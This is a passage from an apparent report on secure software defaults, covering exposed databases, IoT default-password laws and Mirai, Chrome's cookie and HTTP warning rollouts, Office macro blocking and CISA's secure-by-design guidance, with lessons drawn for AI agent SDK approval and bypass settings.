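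MongoDB's instructions for Docker included a command that made this connection. In *Documentation*, a post on the company's forum, a user objected that the command opened the port to the internet even on a machine with a firewall, because Docker changes the firewall's rules. The user reported that a test server was hit by a ransom attack in under an hour, and proposed adding 127.0.0.1 to the command. Morag's decoy servers lasted a few days. The official image also requires no password unless the builder sets a username and password, according to the copy of its documentation at cncfstack. A builder who followed these instructions could end up with an open database without changing MongoDB's listening address.

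### Redis and the error message that explains itself

In 2015 Redis had the same weakness as MongoDB. Its example configuration file used localhost, but the server listened on every network interface if someone started it without a file. That November antirez wrote that he did not want to annoy developers, and that a stricter default would achieve little because people who could not connect would delete the localhost line and restart. To show how dangerous an exposed server was, he published a working attack on Redis. Attackers used it against many servers in the following days, and he began looking for a remedy.

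He called the remedy protected mode. It applies when the builder has set neither a password nor a listening address. The server still accepts connections from other machines, but it replies only with an error message containing the reason the connection failed, several ways to proceed and a warning against exposing the server to the internet. A MongoDB user in the same position may see only "Connection refused" and is more likely to search the web for help.

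A Redis server in protected mode still answers outside connections, so a scan can find the installations that the default has protected. A few months after the release, antirez reported in *An Overview of Redis Security* that he had found 8,786 Redis servers on Shodan, of which 2,426 returned the error. Only three of the 2,429 servers running the new version were open. Most of the 2,426 would presumably have been open under the old default, since they had no password and were reachable from the internet. No evidence this strong is available for MongoDB, because a server that listens only on localhost never appears in a scan.

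In 2018 antirez asked Shodan for a breakdown of open Redis servers by version and learned that many were running Redis 4.0, though fewer than 3.0. He also heard of ready-made virtual machine images whose installation script removed protected mode without their users knowing. He concluded that a safe default that users can easily disable reduces incidents by some percentage but does not make them rare.

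Haber (2020) was more optimistic in *The Number of Unsecured Redis Servers Keeps Declining*, but his figures do not show a steady decline. He gives 9,916 open servers around 2017, 17,443 a year later, and the more than 8,000 that Trend Micro found in cloud services in 2020. Haber, who worked for the company behind Redis, also inferred that administrators of open servers on newer versions had deliberately disabled protected mode. Many may not have made that choice, because the official Redis container image turns protected mode off so that other containers can connect, according to its documentation (also copied by cncfstack). Docker (2022) reported that developers had downloaded the image more than a billion times by August 2022.

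### Elasticsearch and the price of a password

Elasticsearch, Elastic's search engine and database, began listening only on localhost by default in version 2.0. Elastic's *Network changes* told users to set another address when they moved to production, and *Connectivity issues with a new/upgraded 2.X cluster* offered help to users whose machines could no longer find each other. Elasticsearch often runs on several machines, so many serious users had to make it listen on an address other machines could reach, after which they needed a password.

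Elastic required a paid Gold subscription for user accounts, access rules and encrypted traffic. Most users had not bought one, so Elastic could not turn these features on by default and could protect free users only while they stayed on localhost. Once they moved beyond it, they could pay, set up their own firewall, or install an add-on such as Search Guard. Kressin (2019) says in *Security for Elasticsearch was always free with Search Guard* that Search Guard's free edition had nearly the same features, though he was promoting a competing product. In January 2017 Rapid7 found about 18,000 Elasticsearch servers on the internet, and attackers were holding 58 percent of them for ransom.

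Amazon, a larger competitor, released a free distribution of Elasticsearch on 11 March 2019, according to Sematext's *Open Distro for Elasticsearch Review*. An outside specialist told InfoQ (2019) that its security and monitoring features closely matched those of Elastic's extension package. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, justified the release by saying that open-source Elasticsearch "lacks even basic security features". In May, Elastic made its core security features free but still charged for extras such as single sign-on, according to The Hacker News (2019). Elastic presented this as the next step after opening the code a year earlier and did not mention Amazon, but the timing suggests that competition at least hurried the decision.

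Free security stayed optional for almost three years, until Elastic turned it on by default in version 8.0, released on 10 February 2022 according to TechDecisions' *Elastic Announces the General Availability of Elastic 8.0* (2022). Elastic made the change because teams would skip security while building a trial on a local network with sample data, then put the trial into production without adding it, according to its *Getting started with security enabled by default in three easy steps* (2021). To keep setup easy, Elastic had each new installation generate its own password and encryption keys during startup. It did not change the security settings of clusters upgraded from earlier versions.

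Price alone does not explain insecure defaults, because MongoDB's free software included password protection and left it off by default. But vendors still offer stricter defaults in their commercial products. Redis Enterprise does not let users create a database without a password, and Haber recommends it to people who do not want to review the free version's security settings themselves.

### How far the new defaults helped

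The localhost default did not keep MongoDB off the internet. Shodan cannot see a server that listens only on localhost, so the more than 200,000 servers Morag found were all accepting outside connections. Some may have been old versions that listened on 0.0.0.0 by default, but on newer versions a person or an image must have set a wider address. Yet only about 1.5 percent were open to everybody. Horowitz had hoped that people who deliberately turned on networking would also think about passwords, and the 2026 figures are consistent with that. Years of publicity about ransom attacks or better firewalls at cloud providers could also have had this effect, and no study has separated these causes.

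The new defaults gave the least protection where nobody performed a fresh installation, because upgrades kept old configuration files and copied images carried settings that their users had never seen. Some of the resulting harm can reach people outside the company that runs the database. *NoSQL Breakdown*, a peer-reviewed scan of 67.7 million cloud addresses in 2019 and 2020, found 12,276 misconfigured databases of various makes, and 742 potentially vulnerable websites that depended on databases anyone could write to. The servers that connect agents to their tools can also spread through copied commands and images.

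MongoDB has kept the restriction despite the trouble it caused. *IP Binding in Self-Managed Deployments*, part of the version 8.0 manual, still gives localhost as the default. Keeping it is fairly easy for the vendor, since a builder who needs a wider address usually changes one line and does not run into the restriction again. A password would protect the server after that change, but self-managed MongoDB still does not require one by default.

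## Default passwords and the laws that banned them

MongoDB required no password by default, so anyone could use an exposed server. Many home routers, security cameras and video recorders did require one, but their makers set the same password on every unit, which protected owners hardly any better. In 2016 attackers used these factory passwords to take over hundreds of thousands of devices. California, the UK and Australia have since banned the practice.

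### One password for a whole product line

When every camera in a product line ships with the same password, anyone who buys one or finds its manual online learns the login for all the others and can scan the internet for them. In *Smart devices*, a page from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, Carla V warns that people can easily find default passwords online and share them.

A complicated password does not help if every unit has the same one. Few people would guess "7ujMko0admin", but it was the factory password of cameras made by the Chinese company Dahua, and attackers used it in 2016. A mediocre password that differs from unit to unit at least forces an attacker to start again with each device.

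Owners could solve the problem by changing the password, but most may not, according to *RTFM* (2024), a paper on the guidance that device developers get. The reasons are much the same as for pension savers who keep the default fund. A camera works without the owner ever logging in to its administration page, and it may have no screen to prompt them to. Some makers build the password into the software, where the owner may be unable to change it. Weak, guessable or built-in passwords come first on a well-known list of the top ten weaknesses in connected devices, according to *Large-Scale (Semi-)Automated Security Assessment of Consumer IoT Devices* (2025).

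### How Mirai spread

Mirai was malicious software that copied itself between connected devices to build a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that an attacker controls remotely. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs its history from its published source code, decoy devices and scans that reached 4.7 million internet addresses the researchers were monitoring.

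A device infected with Mirai contacted random addresses and looked for Telnet, an old unencrypted protocol for controlling a machine with text commands. If a device answered, Mirai tried ten logins picked at random from a list of 62. When one worked, Mirai sent the device's address and login to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai. The newly infected device then began scanning too.

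If a device's login was on the list, an infected device had about a one in six chance of trying it in a single visit. Thousands of infected devices were scanning, so a vulnerable device received many visits. After 12 visits, the chance that at least one had included the right login was nearly 90 percent, assuming that each visit tried ten different logins, chosen independently of other visits.

Mirai infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and nearly 65,000 in its first 20 hours. In September 2016 it controlled between 200,000 and 300,000 devices. It peaked at 600,000 in late November, after a new variant began to exploit a software flaw in home routers. Accounts of Mirai often give the peak, but the September figure better measures what factory passwords alone made possible.

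Most of the infected devices that Antonakakis and colleagues could identify were cameras, video recorders and routers. Which devices were infected depended strongly on the market shares and design decisions of a handful of manufacturers, so a few vendors' choices exposed a large part of the internet. Those vendors had some warning, because the earlier botnets BASHLITE and Carna had also used default logins, and Carna had taken over 420,000 devices.

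### The attack on Dyn

The attackers used Mirai for denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines send a target more traffic than it can handle. On 21 October 2016 they attacked Dyn, a company that helped translate website names into the numerical addresses computers use. The attack disrupted access to sites including Amazon, GitHub, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter.

Antonakakis and colleagues counted 23 attack commands against Dyn in under six hours. About 71 percent of the 107,000 addresses in Dyn's sample of the attacking machines also appeared in their records of Mirai scans, so machines outside the Mirai botnet may also have taken part. They think the attacker was probably aiming at gaming services, rather than the other websites people lost access to that day, because the targeted addresses at Dyn all had links to Sony's PlayStation network.

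Dyn and the users of those websites bore much of the loss, though they had not built, bought or configured the cameras. The cameras' owners probably noticed little, since most infected devices scanned at less than 250 bytes per second. Restarting a device removed the infection, but Mirai could return because the password was still the same.

The victims also had little influence over the owners. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam accounted for 41.5 percent of the infections at the time of Mirai's first big attack, while half of the targets were in the United States. Owners were hard to warn as well, because no public record shows who owns a particular camera. By late February 2017 the botnet had shrunk to about 100,000 devices. The number on Telefónica's network in Colombia fell by 98.5 percent, which suggests that some internet providers stepped in, although they hadn't chosen the default passwords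 either.

### What the laws require

California's SB 327, in force since 1 January 2020, requires makers of connected devices to give them "a reasonable security feature or features", according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. If people can log in to a device from outside the local network, its maker can meet this duty in two ways, under the password clause reproduced in Justia's *2018 California Code* (2018). Either "the preprogrammed password is unique to each device manufactured", or the device "requires a user to generate a new means of authentication before access is granted" for the first time.

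A maker that follows either route has met the general duty, but this is not strictly a ban, because a maker that follows neither could still argue that some other feature was reasonable. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, legislators later added another route, which lets a device qualify through a security label that meets criteria from NIST, the US standards institute.

The British rule is closer to a ban. The UK Government's *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023) apply to consumer products and came into force on 29 April 2024. Passwords must be "unique per product" or "defined by the user of the product". Passwords that are unique per product may not be numbered in sequence (password1, password2), use public information, copy the serial number without encrypting it, or be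 "otherwise guessable in a manner unacceptable as part of good industry practice".

The regulations do not apply while a product is in its factory state, however, so a maker can still ship a shared password for the first setup. *The teeth of the UK's IoT security legislation*, a commentary on the draft, accepts this as practical but not ideal, and says the password may be used only to reach the point where the owner can choose a unique one. The ban on guessable passwords covers only passwords set by the maker, so an owner may still choose "123456". The regulations also exclude cryptographic keys and the API keys that software uses as credentials.

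Australia's standards closely follow the British ones (Australian Government, *Explanatory Statement*, 2025) and took effect on 4 March 2026 (MinterEllison, *Cyber security standards for consumer smart devices*). The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a secure default configuration but does not address passwords directly. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has only asked vendors to stop using default passwords.

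### Enforcement so far

The maximum British penalty is £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), which enforces the regulations, has been cautious. In its guidance, *Regulations: consumer connectable product security*, it promises a "pragmatic and proportionate" approach that takes account of how new the law is.

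OPSS's delivery report for 2025/26 describes more than 100 product assessments and checks on over 200 manufacturers' policies for handling reports of security flaws. It calls this work "building evidence for future enforcement". Its account of this work gives no pass rate and mentions no fines. The enforcement actions that OPSS lists for October 2025 to March 2026 concern cables, doors, toys and foaming soap, but no connected devices. If manufacturers have changed their default passwords, fear of fines is therefore probably not the only reason. Large retailers may refuse to stock products that break the law, and a manufacturer that sells worldwide may prefer one production process to two.

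### Whether new devices comply

The British government's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (DSIT, 2024) surveyed 33 manufacturers just before the British rules began. Seventeen already met the password requirement for all their products, and none said they did not intend to meet it. A separate search of public information on 70 companies found 32 that complied at least partly. The survey probably overstates compliance, because its organisers had identified 394 manufacturers, and some of those they reached declined to take part for fear of revealing that they did not comply.

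Days after the law took effect, SafeShark, a company that sells compliance testing, said that 92 of 124 products failed, a much worse figure, according to Advanced Television's *Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (2024). But the failures it described were websites that omitted required information, such as how long the maker would supply security updates, and it gave no separate figure for passwords. In 2025 over half of manufacturers still offered researchers no way to report a security flaw, according to IoT Insider. Companies may find it easier to change how they set passwords at the factory than to staff an inbox for security reports for years.

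The evidence on passwords themselves is more encouraging, though limited. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026) examined six consumer devices and found no shared default passwords. One was an internet camera, the type of product most associated with shared default passwords, and its local account stayed off until the owner created a password. The paper also cites an earlier study of 270 devices. Researchers found manuals for 170 of them, and 4.7 percent of those documented a default password. A manual may omit a password that exists, so the true share could be higher.

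A device can meet the password rule and still be easy to attack. Mandalari's *Still Smart, Still Insecure* reports poor results from tests of smart plugs, bulbs and a media streamer from well-known brands, some of which advertise compliance labels.

### Whether the botnets have declined

Attackers have kept trying factory logins. After Mirai's source code was released, other attackers built dozens of variants, according to *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, which recorded 300 million attempts to compromise 7,500 decoy devices. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* reports that nearly 98 percent of password-guessing attempts on decoys run by the security company Kaspersky in the first half of 2023 targeted Telnet. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants*, a 2025 review, still lists changing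 the default password as one of the easiest defences.

These figures count attempts, not successes, and attempts take attackers almost no effort. The Kaspersky figure also predates the British law. Even a fully effective ban would take years to have a visible effect on botnets, because it does nothing about cameras already installed. The total size of botnets would not show whether a ban worked either, because attackers can switch to software flaws, as they did with home routers in 2016. Antonakakis and colleagues expected this, and called random passwords "a first step". They also wanted devices to ship with their ports closed, so that strangers could not reach the login.

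### Why a ban was possible

Legislators can describe a default password shared across units in one sentence. Such a password is unsafe in any home, so the rule does not have to cover how the owner uses the camera. An inspector who suspects a breach can buy two cameras and compare their passwords.

Compliance is also cheap. *RTFM* describes the usual method, in which the maker generates a random password for each unit during manufacture, stores it on the device and puts it on a label. A factory reset restores that password, so an owner who forgets a new one can get back in. Manufacturers told DSIT that the security requirements were generally straightforward, except for stating how long updates would last. They worried more about having to scrap stock already in warehouses, which the law also covered.

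Without a law, a maker had little reason to bear even this small cost. Buyers cannot easily tell in a shop which devices have default passwords, and the harm falls mostly on people other than the buyer. Once the law bans default passwords for every seller, none loses customers to a rival with a simpler setup. This depends on the law reaching every seller, and enforcement is harder on third-party online marketplaces, which carried 88 percent of the brands that DSIT's researchers mapped.

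The safe version also takes little effort from the owner, who types a password from a label once or chooses one during setup. People therefore have little reason to campaign for the old default or try to restore it.

### Agent settings that a similar rule could cover

A server that lets an agent use tools and accepts connections from other machines without a login closely resembles a device with a shared default password. The unsafe state can be described in one sentence, and an intruder's use of the tools may harm strangers. The protection is also easy to provide, since Elasticsearch already generates a password for each new installation. A rule would need an exception for servers that listen only on localhost, much as the Californian clause applies only to logins from outside the local network.

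Sample code with a working key that every builder copies would be an even closer match to a default password. But the British regulations exclude API keys, so they would not cover it even if they extended to agent software.

The harder problem with agent servers is finding the seller. A regulator can act against a camera's manufacturer, importer or retailer. But developers often publish agent servers as free code, and the person who makes one reachable from the internet may be someone following a tutorial. A law aimed at vendors would cover the default in a commercial SDK but miss many of the servers that people run.

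No such rule would work for how often an agent should ask for approval, because the right frequency depends on the task and on what the agent can reach. Requiring a prompt for every action would not be reliably safer, because it can cause approval fatigue. Every prompt also interrupts the user, whereas the camera's owner deals with a password once. Even if all vendors had to meet the same minimum, one could still gain by asking for approval less often than its rivals.

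Shipping an agent in bypass mode falls somewhere between these cases. A one-sentence law could forbid bypass mode as a default and leave builders free to switch it on, just as owners remain free to choose a bad password. A law could also require the SDK to make the builder choose an approval setting before the first run, like a camera that will not work until the owner sets a password. Someone would then have to make the decision, but a builder in a hurry might well choose bypass mode.

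## Browser and Office settings that broke existing sites and files

Tightening a default is harder for browser makers and Microsoft than for a camera maker, because websites and documents made by other people depend on the old setting. A camera maker can start giving each new unit its own password without affecting the cameras already in people's homes. A browser or Office update can break a login page or a spreadsheet, and the person who sees the failure usually cannot fix it.

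### Cookies without a label

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser. The browser sends it back with later requests so that the site can, for example, recognise someone who has logged in. SameSite is a cookie setting that controls whether the browser includes the cookie in requests that start on a different website.

A browser that sends cookies with every request is open to an attack called cross-site request forgery. If a bank customer logs in and then opens a malicious page in another tab, the page can make the browser submit a transfer form to the bank. The browser attaches the login cookie, so the bank receives what looks like an order from its customer. The new cookie default was meant to prevent this attack, according to Redmondmag's *SameSite Cookie Changes Rolled Back* (2020).

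Developers could already protect their cookies by labelling them, but browsers sent unlabelled cookies even with requests from other sites. In September 2019 Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, announced that Chrome 80 would treat unlabelled cookies as "Lax". The browser sends a Lax cookie when somebody follows a link to the site, but not when another site submits a form to it. Developers who needed a cookie to work across sites could label it "None" if they also restricted it to encrypted connections. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, cross-site use now needed explicit permission.

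Some legitimate features depend on the same kind of request as cross-site request forgery. Chromium's *SameSite Updates* told developers to test logins that go through another company's account, services spread over several domains, and content embedded from other sites. The fix was usually to add "SameSite=None" and "Secure" to each affected cookie. But sites that still used unencrypted connections had to encrypt them first, and developers had to check a list of incompatible software because some older browsers and apps could not handle "None".

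### The rollout and its reversal

Google did not switch the default for everybody at once.

| Date | Who received the new cookie default |
|---|---|
| Early October 2019 | Half of users on the two earliest test versions, except on company-managed computers |
| 31 October 2019 | Half of beta users, including those on company-managed computers |
| Week of 17 February 2020 | A limited group of users on the ordinary ("stable") release |
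| 3 April 2020 | Nobody on the stable release; the test versions stayed at half |
| 14 July 2020 | A growing share of stable users again |
| 11 August 2020 | All stable users, as they restarted the browser |

The beta test began one version later than planned, after users and business customers objected. The Chromium team used the extra time to add settings that let company administrators restore the old behaviour.

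Chrome 80 came out on 4 February with the new SameSite default switched off, so Google could later turn it on for a chosen share of users and turn it off again without shipping another version. Google turned it off on 3 April, when the change had reached about half of stable users and had unexpectedly broken some sites. Chromium Blog's *Temporarily rolling back SameSite Cookie Changes* (2020) gave the pandemic as the reason. According to Search Engine Journal, Google wanted to keep banking, online groceries, government services and healthcare stable while people depended on them.

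The rollback lasted just over three months, and the rule came back unchanged. Chromium Blog's *Resuming SameSite Cookie Changes in July* (2020) gave nearly seven weeks' notice of the return. Google had also said from the start that it hoped to resume over the summer, so developers had little reason to think the old default was back for good. Because Google could attribute the rollback to a temporary crisis, it never had to concede that the rule was wrong. A vendor that withdraws a default because customers dislike it has a harder time bringing it back.

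### Two minutes for a login

Chromium deliberately left one gap in the new default. Some sites send visitors to another company's page to log in, and that page then submits a form back to the original site. The original site needs its own cookie to match the reply to the visitor, but under the Lax rule the browser would withhold it.

Chromium therefore let browsers send an unlabelled cookie with such a form if the cookie was no more than two minutes old. Most people finish logging in within that time. The exception also gives attackers two minutes after a site sets a cookie to attack the user.

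The time limit made failures hard to reproduce. A login could work for a developer who tested it quickly but fail for a customer who stopped to look for a password. Chromium advised developers to test with delays shorter and longer than two minutes. It also provided one flag that cut the limit to ten seconds and another that removed the exception, so that developers could see how their sites would eventually behave.

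Chromium called the exception temporary, but its launch page, last updated in March 2021, gave no date for removing it. Administrators could use company settings to restore the old behaviour for named domains, which Chromium recommended, or for all cookies, which it discouraged. Chromium first promised to keep these settings for at least 12 months after Chrome 80, then extended this to July 2021 because of the rollback. It also removed the switches that let individual users turn the new rules off.

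Android apps that embed web pages received the new default only when their developers updated them for Android 12, so existing apps kept working but remained exposed to the old risk. MongoDB upgrades had a similar effect when customers kept their old configuration files.

### Defaults that threatened advertising revenue

Advertisers could still follow people between websites after the SameSite change. They do this largely with third-party cookies, which belong to a company other than the one whose site the visitor has opened, and they could keep using these cookies by adding the "None" label. Browser makers met a different kind of resistance when they chose defaults that threatened tracking itself.

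Do Not Track was a signal that a browser could send to ask websites not to track its user. The browser could not enforce the request, so it worked only if the companies receiving it cooperated. Microsoft turned the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10, and advertisers declined to honour it. They argued that a setting chosen by Microsoft was not evidence of what the user wanted. The argument served their interests, but it had some merit, since researchers who study defaults make the same point about people who never opt out of organ donation.

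A browser can block third-party cookies without advertisers' cooperation by refusing to accept or send them. Safari and Firefox began restricting these cookies by default. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, announced that Chrome would block them too, but postponed the change repeatedly and then abandoned it.

Competition concerns, as well as Google's commercial interest, stood in the way of removing third-party cookies. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority investigated whether the change would damage rival advertising companies, which depended on the cookies more than Google did because Google has its own data about people who use its services. Google promised the authority that it would not remove the cookies until these concerns had been resolved. A restrictive default can therefore also favour the vendor that sets it, and a regulator may have good reason to slow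 it down. Publishers and advertisers also told Google that they were not ready.

The two cookie changes burdened different groups. Site developers could make a short repair for SameSite and continue their business as before, but advertisers whose tracking cookies the browser refused could not have fixed the problem by relabelling them.

### How many people click through a warning

When a vendor cannot block something outright, it can warn the user and let them continue. Browsers do this when a site's certificate, the digital document that proves its identity, fails a check. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but the certificate may also have expired or the server may be badly configured. Research on these warnings, also called SSL warnings, shows how people respond to security prompts in ordinary use.

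*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested the common belief that everyone ignores browser security warnings. The study used measurements built into Firefox and Chrome to record more than 25 million warnings.

| Warning | Share of warnings that users clicked through |
|---|---|
| Firefox, malware and phishing | About 10% |
| Chrome, malware and phishing | About 25% |
| Firefox, certificate problem | 33% |
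| Chrome, certificate problem | 70% |

Most of the warnings about malicious sites stopped people. The gap between Chrome and Firefox on certificate warnings is harder to explain, because both browsers were warning about the same kind of problem. Adrienne Porter Felt's team at Google showed some Chrome users a copy of the Firefox warning to find out how much of the gap came from the design.

In slides she marked as work in progress, Felt reported that 68 percent of Chrome users continued past Chrome's own warning and 56 percent past the copy of Firefox's, with a note that the second figure might be 47. Firefox users continued past the original 33 percent of the time. On these figures, the warning's appearance accounted for between a third and 60 percent of the gap between the browsers. The copy left out a second pop-up that Firefox users had to answer before continuing. The rest of the gap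 may come from that extra step, differences between the two browsers' users, or how often they had seen such warnings before.

Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) then designed a new Chrome warning to help people understand the danger and to keep them away from the site. The new page made the safe choice a prominent button. To continue to the site, users had to click a less visible link marked "Advanced", which led to a technical explanation and a second link. *Improving SSL Warnings* calls this approach "opinionated design".

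In a controlled field experiment, Google's redesigned Chrome security warning raised the share of people who stayed away from the flagged site from 31 to 58 percent, according to Sophos' *Google redesigns security warnings after 70% of Chrome users ignore them*. After release, the share rose from 37 to 62 percent. The experiment's gain of 27 percentage points, sometimes given as "nearly 30% more" users, nearly doubled the share who stayed away.

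Threatpost reports that Google estimated the extra step deterred between 2 and 15 percent of people from continuing. Google acknowledged that hiding the link to continue annoys people who have to get past a false alarm, and a browser cannot reliably tell a site owner's carelessness from an attack.

Felt and colleagues got far more people to follow the warning's advice, but they failed at their other aim. None of the wordings they tried helped people understand the warning well. Felt concluded in her slides that "Opinionated design works where text fails". This is useful to people who write security prompts, but it should also worry them, because users who click the prominent button without understanding the risk would probably also click it when it leads to the unsafe choice.

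These studies cover warnings that most people rarely see. CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports that Akhawe and Felt advised designers to limit the number of warnings people encounter. A 62 percent success rate therefore doesn't predict how carefully people will read an approval prompt that an agent shows many times a day.

### Asking before an unencrypted page

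Browsers show certificate warnings for sites that attempt encryption but get it wrong. For sites that use plain HTTP, which is unencrypted, Chrome for years showed only a "Not Secure" label in the address bar. Anyone who controls the network between a visitor and an HTTP site can read the page or replace it. Attackers have used this to compromise people's devices, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025).

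*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) describes several faults in the label. People overlook it, and it appears only after the connection has exposed their data. Many sites also use HTTP only briefly, to redirect visitors to an encrypted (HTTPS) page, so the browser never has time to show the label.

Google could have put a warning in front of every HTTP site much earlier, but users would have seen it very often, because only about 30 to 45 percent of page loads in Chrome used HTTPS in 2015. That share reached 95 to 99 percent by around 2020 and then rose little.

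Google moved gradually toward the stricter default. In July 2021, Chromium announced an optional mode that showed a full-page warning before HTTP sites, and said it would explore making the mode the default (quoted in Willison, 2021). In *Intent to Ship* (Thompson, 2023), the Chrome team proposed that the browser try HTTPS first for every page and quickly fall back to HTTP if that failed. This protected people without prompting them, but in August 2023, 5 to 10 percent of traffic was still on HTTP (9to5Google, 2023).

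A warning on even 1 page load in 50 would interrupt most people regularly. Google reduced the number of warnings in two ways. Chrome shows the warning only on the first visit to a site and stores the user's answer for 15 days, and each new visit restarts that period. By default, it also doesn't warn about private sites, such as a router's settings page at 192.168.0.1 or a company's internal pages.

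Private sites were the largest source of HTTP traffic. Their owners cannot easily get a trusted certificate, because thousands of networks use the same address, which nobody owns. An attacker has to be on the same local network to exploit these sites. Leaving them out of the measurement raised the share of HTTPS from 84 to nearly 97 percent on Linux and from 95 to 98 percent on Windows.

Both exemptions give up some protection. A person who visits the same insecure site every week accepts the risk once and may never see the warning again, even if an attacker turns up a year later. But the remaining warnings are rare enough for people to notice.

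Thompson and colleagues then tested the default on a small percentage of Chrome 141 users. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the 95th-percentile user fewer than three. Google accepted that rate and announced in October 2025 that the default would change a year later. By comparison, an agent that asked for approval 20 times an hour would show three prompts in nine minutes.

During the year, Google contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic. Many could switch to HTTPS without much difficulty but had never given it attention, often because their HTTP pages only forwarded visitors elsewhere. Makers of routers and similar devices had avoided HTTPS on their setup pages because browsers blocked encrypted pages from contacting unencrypted devices at home. Google added a permission that let users approve such contact.

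In April 2026 Google planned to turn the warning on by default, first for more than a billion people who had already chosen Chrome's enhanced protection and so were likely to tolerate a few more prompts. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *谷歌 Chrome 154 浏览器发布* that Chrome 154 came out on 22 September 2026, and it expected the warning to affect home routers. The exemption for private addresses should prevent most of these problems. On 21 October Google announced that the warning was on by default for all users.

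Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026) reports that, in Google's early figures, nearly 95 percent of desktop users saw no warning in a given week and fewer than 1 percent saw three or more. Warnings were rarer still on phones. These rates look better than those in the 2025 experiment, perhaps because the contacted companies had switched by then, although the two sets of figures may not cover the same mix of users. Google's figures count how often people saw a warning but not how many turned back, which matters more for security.

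Users can still turn the warning off in Chrome's settings, and anyone who had already made a choice keeps that choice. Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome’s “Ask-before-HTTP” warning* also describes a company setting that exempts named sites, and another that lets administrators force the warning on or off for everybody. Developers who run automated tests can exempt a site with a command-line flag that begins with the word "unsafely", so the risk is visible to anyone who copies it.

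### Macros in Office files

Microsoft faced the same trade-off with documents. A macro is a small program inside an Office file, used for tasks such as filling in a monthly report. Attackers had long emailed documents with macros that installed malicious software. Office did not run these macros until the user clicked a button in a notice, so attackers wrote documents that persuaded people to click it.

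Microsoft then changed the default so that Office blocked macros in files from the internet and no longer offered the button to enable them. Customers who relied on such files complained, and Microsoft paused the change, then restored it a few weeks later. Users can still run a blocked macro by opening the file's properties and marking the file as safe, and administrators can exempt trusted locations.

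The old button let a user enable macros with one click, at the moment when they most wanted to see the document. Unblocking macros now takes several steps outside the document, so a user has to do it deliberately. After the change, attackers sent fewer macro attachments and moved to other file types, much as Mirai's successors turned from factory passwords to software flaws. The block made one easy method of attack less useful, but the drop in macro attachments overstates how much safer email became.

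### How a vendor can tighten a default in use

Google completed the cookie and HTTP changes with much the same method, and the differences between them suggest which parts of it mattered. Google measured breakage from the cookie change during the rollout, which reached about half of stable users before Google reversed it. The HTTP team knew its warning rate a year before launch. That rate was also easier to measure, because Chrome can count the warnings it shows but may be unable to distinguish a login that fails because of a missing cookie from any other page.

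Early notice helps only if it reaches the people who can fix the problem. Visitors to an HTTP site cannot add encryption, so Google contacted the organisations responsible for the traffic. A general announcement would probably have missed the companies that had never thought about their forwarding pages.

Exceptions worked best when they were narrow. The two-minute cookie exception for logins and the HTTP exception for private addresses each cover a specific kind of breakage. Exempting all logins or all company networks would have been simpler, but would have kept much of the old risk. The cookie exception also shows that a temporary exception needs an end date, because without one, those who rely on it have no reason to stop.

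An override of a secure default should cover as little as possible and require a deliberate act. If a company can exempt one old site from the HTTP warning, it doesn't have to turn the warning off for every site. Similarly, a builder who wants an agent to run one more command without asking should be able to allow that command alone, without turning off approval for the others.

Agent SDK vendors cannot copy all of this. Chrome updates itself, so Google can change a default for 1 percent of its users, watch the results and reverse the change the same day. An SDK vendor has to wait for builders to update and may have no record of what failed afterwards. It can still warn builders one version ahead, apply the stricter default to new projects first, and ask a few large customers to test it.

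An SDK vendor also has an advantage over a browser maker, because the builder who receives the notice can usually fix the problem. People who visited a broken site in 2020 had to wait for someone else to fix it. A builder whose agent loses access to a folder can add it to the permitted list if the error message names the folder and the setting, much as the error from Redis's protected mode lists ways to proceed.

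## CISA's Secure by Design pledge and its advice on AI agents

The British password law gave manufacturers no choice about one default. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends federal networks and works with the operators of critical infrastructure, has tried to persuade software vendors to change many defaults. It published guidance for vendors in 2023 and invited them to sign a pledge in 2024. In 2026 it helped write advice on AI agents, which leaves much more of the security work to the organisations that run them.

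### Why CISA wanted vendors to take responsibility

CISA first published its secure-by-design guidance in April 2023 and released an expanded edition, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, that October. Seventeen other bodies co-signed the expanded edition, including the NSA, the FBI and agencies from a dozen other countries.

The guidance has three principles. Vendors should take responsibility for their customers' security. They should be open about security, for example by publishing complete records of vulnerabilities and figures on how many customers use strong logins. Their senior executives should lead the work, have power over product spending, and receive bonuses and promotions that depend partly on customers' security.

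Owning customers' outcomes means that a vendor judges itself by whether its customers became safer, not by how much it spent on security. CISA argues that responsibility should fall on whoever is most likely to prevent a break-in. Vendors often choose defaults for ease of use, which leaves unneeded features on and many protections off. Millions of customers then have to find and fix the same settings, often without the staff to do it. When a vendor makes a default safer, all of its new customers get the change.

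CISA also objects when a vendor explains a break-in by saying the customer hadn't turned on a protection. It wants the vendor to say whether that protection would have stopped the attack and, if so, to consider turning it on for everyone at no charge. MongoDB gave this kind of explanation in 2015, when it attributed exposed databases to the way users configured them, and it changed the default two years later.

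CISA calls products secure by default if they are "resilient against prevalent exploitation techniques out of the box without added charge". The definition covers only common attacks. It also rules out charging extra for such protections, as Elastic did until 2019 by selling password protection as part of a subscription. CISA compares these protections to seatbelts, which carmakers include in every new car. Customers may still change the default settings, but the product should warn them that this raises their risk unless they add some other protection.

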